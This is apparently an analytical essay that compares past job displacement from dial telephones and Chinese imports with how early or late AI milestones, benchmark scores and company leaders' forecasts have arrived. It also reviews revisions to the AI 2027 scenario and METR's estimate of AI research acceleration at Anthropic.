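Women who kept working after their city switched were about 11 percentage points more likely than operators in cities that hadn't switched to have changed occupation or industry, and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Their occupations paid about 5% less. This figure is based on women's median pay in each occupation in 1940, so it doesn't reflect pay cuts for women who stayed in the same type of job.

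These averages understate the loss to the women who wanted to stay. According to AT&T's internal memos, up to 40% of operators left each year, so many in the sample would have left anyway. Across all ages, the switch removed about a third of the operators who would otherwise still have been there ten years later.

A census taken every ten years also misses what happens to operators in the months after the switch. In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less afterwards.

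### Young women who started work later

After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately by 50 to 80%. The number of jobs lost equalled 0.66% of the number of young women in these cities, or about 1.5% of the number with jobs. The figures for young women cover white, American-born women, who made up about 90% of operators. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

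The share of them with any job barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points from a base of about 40%. Among those who worked, the share employed as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8, which together nearly made up for the lost operator jobs. The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, did slightly worse because more of them went into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%.

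The finding of no job losses is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for overall employment, about −0.8 to +0.9 points, includes a fall as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The growth in similar occupations makes such a fall less likely. Wages in those occupations show no clear decline, though Feigenbaum and Gross could have missed a change of up to 10%.

Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for instance, might have wanted for years to hire a stenographer to take patients' notes but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff.

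### Slow nationally but sudden in each city

During the 1930s the share of Bell telephones with dials rose by less than three percentage points a year, but the exchange in Lawrence switched over in a few minutes, and most of the local operating work disappeared. If the change had been spread evenly across exchanges at the same overall pace, most could have reduced their staff without dismissing anyone.

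High turnover could have protected operators if exchanges could have shrunk gradually. With 40% of the staff leaving each year, an exchange that stopped hiring would lose 78% of its operators in three years, close to the 80% reduction that AT&T expected in large cities. However, a manual exchange had to connect every call until the night of the changeover, so it presumably had to keep replacing operators who left. The 40% is also an average, and women who had made operating a career probably left less often.

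The switch came more than fourteen years later in Lowell than in Lawrence, but it was no more gradual. Most women on the Lowell switchboard in 1924 had probably left by 1939, so the delay benefited them. But a woman who was 20 in 1924 and stayed would have been about 35 at the switch, in the age group that lost most. The exchange had also had those years to hire other women into a job that was going to disappear.

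Feigenbaum and Gross did not test whether a more gradual switch would have helped existing operators, because they traced individuals only in the smaller cities. Larger cities converted in stages, and employment among young women held up there too. It is reasonable to infer from the turnover figures that existing operators would have done better with a gradual change, but the study doesn't demonstrate it.

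### Regions that did not recover from Chinese imports

Local economies don't always replace lost jobs as quickly as the young women's experience might suggest. American manufacturing regions lost jobs to imports rather than automation, but the question is still whether local workers can find other jobs. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports put heavy pressure on industries such as textiles and furniture. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes two decades of upheaval in the towns that depended on those industries.

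Competition from these imports stopped rising in 2010, but in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that the more exposed regions had not recovered by 2019. These regions still had less manufacturing, a smaller share of people in work and lower income per head. Import competition since 2000 had reduced manufacturing employment by 1.54% of the population. Other local employers took on few extra workers, and few people moved away. Cheaper goods benefited everyone, but even with generous estimates of those benefits, Autor and colleagues conclude that average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of areas.

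The imports did more lasting damage than the switch to dialling, even though they grew over about ten years and a telephone exchange switched overnight. One difference is that operators were only about 2% of women workers, so even a sudden loss of their jobs was small compared with the local economy. Another is that the cities that switched to dialling kept growing. When a factory that supports a town closes, its suppliers and the shops its workers used lose business too, so fewer local employers are hiring. In such a place, many people would end up without work even if the jobs disappeared over a long period.

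### Changes that wait for a new generation

A girl leaving school could easily learn to type, but an operator's experience was of little use outside a telephone exchange. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar build a general model of this difference in *Technological transitions with skill heterogeneity across generations*. In their model, an economy adjusts to a new technology as existing workers change jobs and young people entering work choose different skills.

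The balance between existing workers and new entrants in the adjustment depends on how specific the required skills are and how much they cost to acquire. If existing workers' skills transfer easily, many can move at once, and the adjustment is quick. If they don't, older workers stay where they are or take worse jobs, and most of the adjustment must come from new entrants. They weigh what a skill will earn over a career against the cost of learning it, as a firm weighs the value of a new machine against its price.

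A workforce adjusts slowly when it relies on new entrants to fill new occupations. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire and are replaced each year. Moving 20% of the workforce into new occupations this way would take eight years if every entrant chose them, and 16 years if half did. During that time, young workers get most of the gains and older workers bear most of the losses. It would help if the change took twice as long, because many more older workers would retire before their jobs disappeared.

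Retraining can also move existing workers, but only as fast as places become available. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens when workers displaced by AI enter a retraining system with limited capacity. Faster adoption displaces the same total number of people in less time, so more of them have to wait, and some leave the workforce permanently. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, there are 100 retraining places a year, and a fifth of those still waiting give up each year. Everyone gets a place if the losses are spread over ten years, but if they happen over five, about 270 people never return to work.

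That conclusion assumes that retraining capacity stays fixed; a government that expanded it could avoid much of the loss. In a companion model from *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), older workers are less likely to complete retraining and more likely to give up, which fits what happened to the operators over 25. The model implies that fast change does more harm in an ageing workforce.

### When a delay helps

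A delay helps most when people know the local date of the change and can plan around it. Converting an exchange took two or three years of preparation, and newspapers reported the coming switch, so a student had enough time to learn to type. An operator with years of seniority had less reason to leave early, since she would give up good pay for a job she could probably still get later. The warning would have helped her more if it had come with an offer of another post or training before the switch. Telephone companies did ask local businesses to find work for displaced operators, but many were still unemployed for a time, according to the Women's Bureau survey.

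Potential entrants must also believe the warning. If young people keep joining an occupation during the delay, as in Lowell, just as many people may be at risk when the change comes. If employers stop recruiting early, much of the reduction in staff can come from retirements and resignations. To do this, employers must be able to introduce the technology in stages or cover the old work with temporary staff until it arrives.

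Finally, other employers must be hiring when the jobs disappear. Switching to dialling reduced young women's employment in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, and manufacturing cities, which had fewer office jobs for women, also adjusted less well. A delay could therefore leave operators worse off. An exchange that put off its switch from 1928 to 1931 would have given its operators three more years of pay, but they would then have had to look for work in the middle of the Depression.

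## AI milestones since 2016, as dated by researchers and by company leaders

Workers have more time to prepare when a technology arrives later than forecast, as the dial telephone did, and less when it arrives early. Since 2016, AI has reached many milestones years before researchers and professional forecasters expected. Company leaders have more often predicted dates that were too early.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

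In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and 352 researchers answered. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded their median dates in June 2023. He counted six milestones that came earlier than predicted and six that came later or were overdue. He judged some dates exactly right, including 2023 for writing a high school history essay.

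The dates in his table give a slightly different count of six early, two on time and eight late, three of them by a year or less. The early ones mostly involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, and had delay factors of 0.5 or 0.6. The five overdue ones, which included laundry and the video game Angry Birds, had by then reached delay factors of 1.2 to 1.75.

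This balance depends partly on when Alexander graded the milestones. All six early ones were predicted for 2026, so in mid-2023 they could only be early or pending. All eight late ones were predicted for dates before 2023. Grading only the milestones that were due would make the researchers look too optimistic, but six of the 15 milestones predicted for 2026 had already happened, which suggests they were too pessimistic.

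Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with mostly new respondents. By June 2023, AI had reached nine milestones before their new median dates. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest of the new dates was 2024.

The size of the errors is better evidence that the dates forecast in 2022 were too late. Respondents gave eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. They did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though an AI had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents thought were four to ten years away, which gives delay factors of about 0.03 to 0.06.

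Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year, just as earlier forecasters kept placing human-level AI about twenty years away. This habit could make the 2016 survey's forecasts look accurate and the 2022 survey's far too late. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, about half the six-year shift that a fixed wait would produce.

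The wording of a question also greatly affected researchers' forecasts. In 2016, their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked about every *occupation* instead, the median was 2138. A delay factor calculated from either date would depend as much on the question's wording as on the researchers' expectations.

### Tests that AI passed early

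In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which gives delay factors of about 0.2 for the superforecasters and 0.4 for the specialists. Doubling the specialists' wait would have moved their date to 2038, thirteen years after the actual result.

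Later forecasters made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who joined an expert forecasting panel in August 2025, compared his own and other people's forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table covers two tests he forecast, FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with answers a computer can check) and LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), and three measures that other forecasters also underestimated.

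| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
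| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. His 2030 forecast for FrontierMath has a delay factor of roughly 0.2 if we treat 94% as close enough to 97%.

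He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of scores as rising by a fixed number of points. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. It reaches 4% after six months and 32% after two years. Someone who saw the first rise and added two points every six months would expect only 10% by then.

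Another group's forecasts for FrontierMath were much more accurate. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, checked a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The same people's forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but these errors were much smaller than Todd's on programming. Forecasters often expected progress to be slower than it was, but some people who followed the field avoided this mistake, at least about a year ahead.

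Doing well on a test is also easier than doing the work it represents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on tests imply. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success in the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. If he is right, the delay factors for test scores are too low for real work.

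Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR reached a more dramatic conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. But the estimate relies on an index of test scores, so it doesn't resolve Naam's objection.

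### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The largest error among the resolved forecasts concerns the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of that rank, and Todd reports that their median date was about 2054. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

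Two results from 2026 might count as milestones. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that it was a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Todd noted in October that formal validation could take several years. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* relays a BBC report that mathematicians still have less confidence in the Navier–Stokes result than in the later one on the Riemann Hypothesis, so it is too early to count the Navier–Stokes result.

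A stronger result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Alpöge published the proof as code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis. People have to check that separately, and make sure the proof contains no hidden assumptions. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two Lean community bodies, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the version in Lean's standard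 library of mathematics, and separate programs checked the proof, which was about 17 million lines long. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. No human yet fully understands the proof, which limits what mathematicians can learn from it. But the computer checks are good evidence that it is correct, and the survey question was about solving a problem, so it seems reasonable to count the milestone as met in November 2026. That gives a delay factor of about 0.07. If we waited for the prize, which could come in late 2028 at the earliest, the factor could still be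 as low as 0.13.

The main doubt is how much of the work AI did. Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not an expert in the parts it worked out. Someone who wanted an AI to solve the problem without human guidance could say the milestone has not been reached.

### A calculation that came out too late

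Surveys collect quick judgements, so a careful calculation might seem safer. The best-known one for AI is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using "biological anchors" such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the supply of *effective* computation was growing. This measure includes better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a method that halves the computation needed counts the same as twice as many chips. If growth is constant, the wait is

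wait = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth)

Cotra's median date was 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200%. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Overall, her model had effective computation growing about 3.6-fold a year, but growth from 2020 to 2025 was measured at 10.7-fold a year.

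Suppose, as a simplified example, that training such an AI takes a trillion times more effective computation than is available today. Reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises annual growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and cuts the wait to 13 years.

Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on algorithms. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, a field where researchers had already found many of the easy improvements, and adjusted its figure towards slower progress. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median estimates. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

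In 2025 John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Its median date moved from 2043 to about 2030. If AI matches people in 2030, the delay factor for Cotra's original date will be about 0.3. Bio Anchors remains unresolved for now. Computation grew faster than Cotra assumed, but we don't yet know whether her biological anchors correctly predict how much computation AI needs to match people.

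### What company leaders promised

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He didn't make clear whose code he meant. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, 14 months after his statement.

| Whose code | Evidence | Factor on three months | Factor on six months |
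|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | At 90% within about seven months | at most 2.3 | at most 1.2 |
| All code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | at least 4.7 | at least 2.3 |
| All useful code worldwide | No reliable count | unknown | unknown |

The first row uses Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which put the overall share of Anthropic's code written by AI at perhaps a majority after seven months. Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of Amodei's claim to come true after 9 to 15 months, a delay factor of 2 to 3.3 if his best guess was 4.5 months. The second row assumes that the share was still below 90% in May 2026.

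jessicata, a blogger who grades AI predictions each year, marked Amodei's claim false "in the relevant sense" as of September 2025. She doesn't think the number of lines is a useful measure, since a simple script can produce any number of them. One of her readers argued that Amodei had been talking about jobs, and so probably meant code with economic value. The same reader suspected that AI's share might be highest at companies doing routine work, so Anthropic's figure may not be the most favourable one. Either way, a programmer whose AI writes 90% of her code still decides what to build and checks whether it works.

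Elon Musk's dates for AI have also slipped, though so far by less than his dates for self-driving cars. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, a forecast that jessicata graded as mostly false. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure". AI can now outpace a professional mathematician on parts of a proof, but it still doesn't write or do physical work as well as the best people. At the end of 2026, the 2024 forecast has a delay factor of at least 1.5, and the 2025 forecast is only now reaching its deadline.

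Amodei's dates for human-level AI are harder to score. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "could come as early as 2026". This is the earliest date he thought plausible, so a later arrival wouldn't contradict him. Anthropic said more firmly in 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That date has not passed. Marcus, a critic of the industry, accuses Amodei of quietly moving his dates back, as Musk has done for a decade. In 2023 Amodei thought something close to AGI might be two to three years away, and in 2025 he still gave two to three years for AI better than almost everyone at almost everything.

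In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it said it had done so. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition the delay factor is about 1, but OpenAI wrote the definition and measured the result itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, which is more supervision than the word "automated" suggests.

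### Todd's rule for company leaders

Todd concludes that company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, a delay factor of 1 to 3. The table compares that range with the delay factors for the claims above, counting time up to the end of 2026 for those that have not yet come true.

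Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Todd dates the forecast to July 2025 and names Schmidt as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics.

| Claim | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | about 11 months | about 11 months | about 1 |
| Schmidt's AI mathematicians | 12 months | 16 months, if the Riemann proof counts | 1.3 |
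| Amodei's 90% of code, for all of Anthropic | 3 to 6 months | more than 14 months | at least 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Musk's AI smarter than any single human | up to 2 years | not yet | at least 1.5 |
| Musk's superintelligence | up to 2 years | not yet | at least 1 |

The claims by OpenAI and Schmidt fit Todd's rule. Amodei's claim fits only if we take his deadline as six months. If we take it as 4.5 months, a threefold delay would have ended after 13.5 months, just before the month in which Anthropic reported a share of over 80%. Musk's other claims may still fit, but his 2015 promise of complete autonomy for Tesla's cars has already taken at least five times as long as he predicted. Todd derived the rule from the past 18 months of progress in AI, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for robots or vehicles.

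He also worked it out after seeing the results, and a range of one to three is wide enough to fit many ordinary errors. Writing down leaders' current claims and checking them in two years would be a better test. Most of the predictions about 2025 on jessicata's list overestimated progress, but she notes that such lists over-represent people who expect the most.

The rule is ambiguous for longer forecasts. An event that a leader predicted in six months but that happened in 18 took three times as long as predicted, but it was also one year late. An event predicted in four years could therefore take twelve if delays grow in proportion to the forecast, or up to five if leaders are usually no more than a year late whatever the horizon. Todd's six-month examples fit both readings, and most of the leaders' longer forecasts are not yet due.

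### Little effect on the economy so far

The forecasters who expected slow progress were right about the economy. Todd, like most of them, predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* reported in early 2026 that companies use AI to summarise meetings and write first drafts, but that the gains from these uses had not clearly raised productivity across the economy. The obstacles include messy data, privacy concerns and the difficulty of redesigning how a firm works.

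People who predicted an immediate effect on jobs did badly. In 2025, one commentator on jessicata's list predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, which jessicata graded false. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that those who expected AI to improve quickly were right, and finds the lack of growth and job losses more puzzling as a result.

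Part of the explanation may be that AI's early abilities were in areas where a computer can check the results, such as proofs and programs. Developers can train AI on millions of attempts at these tasks and test it easily. Few people prove theorems for a living, and most office work has no such automatic check. Deployment has still been faster than most forecasters expected, measured by both revenue and the share of work done with AI. But that share is small, at 5.7% of work tasks, and using AI for a task doesn't mean that the worker's job has changed.

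The missing effect could also be late. Many of the largest capability gains came in 2026, so firms have had only months to respond. Todd still expects AI to help with 12% of work tasks by 2027, about twice the share at the end of 2025.

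## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* gave dates for a chain of events, whereas surveys and company leaders usually date one event at a time. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, and its authors have kept checking the dates. By the following winter, events were behind the scenario's schedule, and the authors' forecasts were years later than its dates. In November 2026 they concluded that AI would probably be able to replace AI researchers in 2027 after all. The scenario's largest events have not happened yet, so its final delay factor is unknown, but we can follow how the forecasts moved later and then earlier again.

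### What the scenario dated

The scenario runs from 2025 to the end of 2027. Its early predictions were modest. In mid-2025, AI agents would be able to order a meal or add up a budget but would be too unreliable to become popular, while coding agents would sometimes save programmers hours or days. A leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June. The predictions become dramatic in 2027, when AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence.

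The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year. This differs from the median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

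Forecasts about AI are often lopsided. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The first half of his probability falls mostly within a few years, and the rest is spread over decades. Comparing the scenario's 2027 date with the median of such a lopsided forecast therefore exaggerates how much he changed his mind.

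### Grading the first year

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's numbers with events and calculated a pace multiplier for each measure. OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, a company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after six months. Dividing the predicted two months by the actual six gives a multiplier of about 0.33.

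The table shows some of the measures. The first two multipliers are rough calculations from the published figures, and the second assumes that the predicted score rose at a steady rate. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI fixes faults in real software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

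| Measure | Scenario | Outcome | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | The authors' central model of the scenario's pace | | 1.04 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | The curve they originally drew | | 0.66 |

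The last two rows compare the same measurements with different forecast curves, because the published graph contained an error. Coding ability was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which curve is treated as the forecast.

Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, though the authors doubted that any company had carried out a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had forecast. The authors had lowered their estimate of this speed-up for early 2025, so their figure for the end of the year was close to the one they had originally given for the beginning.

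Averaging the categories gave multipliers between 0.58 and 0.66, which the authors summarised as about 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but the authors thought these were a worse guide. Using 0.84 would cut the delay factor from about 1.5 to 1.2. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

By July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the overall figure to about 75%. In August, the authors estimated that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as predicted.

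### Turning a multiplier into a date

The scenario's takeoff ends in December 2027, 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same progress takes 32 / 0.65, or about 49 months, so the takeoff ends in May 2029. The takeoff was due to start in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025, and at the slower pace it starts in December 2027. The table repeats the calculation for the later estimates.

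| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 | 1 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2028 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | October 2027 | February 2029 | 1.4 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 | 1.5 |

These dates assume that the multiplier stays constant. In February, the forecasters allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the modelled takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay factor of 1.8 to 1.9. The slowdown they expected therefore added almost as much delay as the lag they had measured.

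### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors' personal forecasts changed more than the multiplier did. They mostly predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. After the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, Lifland's median for this milestone was early 2032, and another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of late 2029.

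In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved both medians more than a year earlier. New models had kept up the fast trend in METR's measurements, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If ten doublings remained, Kokotajlo's change would save 15 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, measured at 80% success, from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months.

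It is hard to say which time horizon would let a company do without programmers, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added methods that don't depend on it. The simplest uses coding uplift, U, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. It assumes that U − 1, the extra speed, doubles at regular intervals:

wait = doubling time × log₂[(U needed − 1) / (U now − 1)]

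Kokotajlo estimated that U was 2, that the extra speed (U − 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need a U of 20. On these estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would give a date of April 2030.

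The table shows the two authors' overall medians for the Automated Coder. The delay factors are measured from April 2025 and use January 2027 as the scenario's date for full coding automation.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Delay factor | Lifland | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | 2.6 | Early 2032 | 3.9 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | 1.8 | Mid-2030 | 3.0 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 1.5 | January 2030 | 2.7 |

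Part of each delay factor comes from comparing a median with a most likely year. The August dates also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The SAR milestone is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be able to automate all white-collar work.

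### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The largest reason for the November change was a report METR published five days earlier. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including computing power, staff numbers and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the pace on well-specified tasks was double (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) that of March 2024 to October 2025.

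The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, possibly because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the estimate. For example, if an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by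 19, the ratio would be 1.9, but if its normal rate was 14, the real acceleration would be only about 1.4.

Outsiders would also have trouble seeing the acceleration. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The faster trend shows up in internal models, three of which finished training between July and October.

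Employees reported a much larger effect, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

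Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

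Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions, and some were unwelcome. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These disagreements give some reason to trust METR's judgement, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

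### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A faster pace matters more for the scenario if AI caused it, because better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. A one-off increase in spending would not have this feedback effect. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in *training* compute, the computing power used to produce the models, was not the cause.

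That leaves the computing power researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective research labour and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, progress doubles. If compute had stayed the same, the extra labour would have raised progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. AI labour therefore accounts for 46% of the extra speed in this example, and Tadepalli likewise puts the share at Anthropic below 50%.

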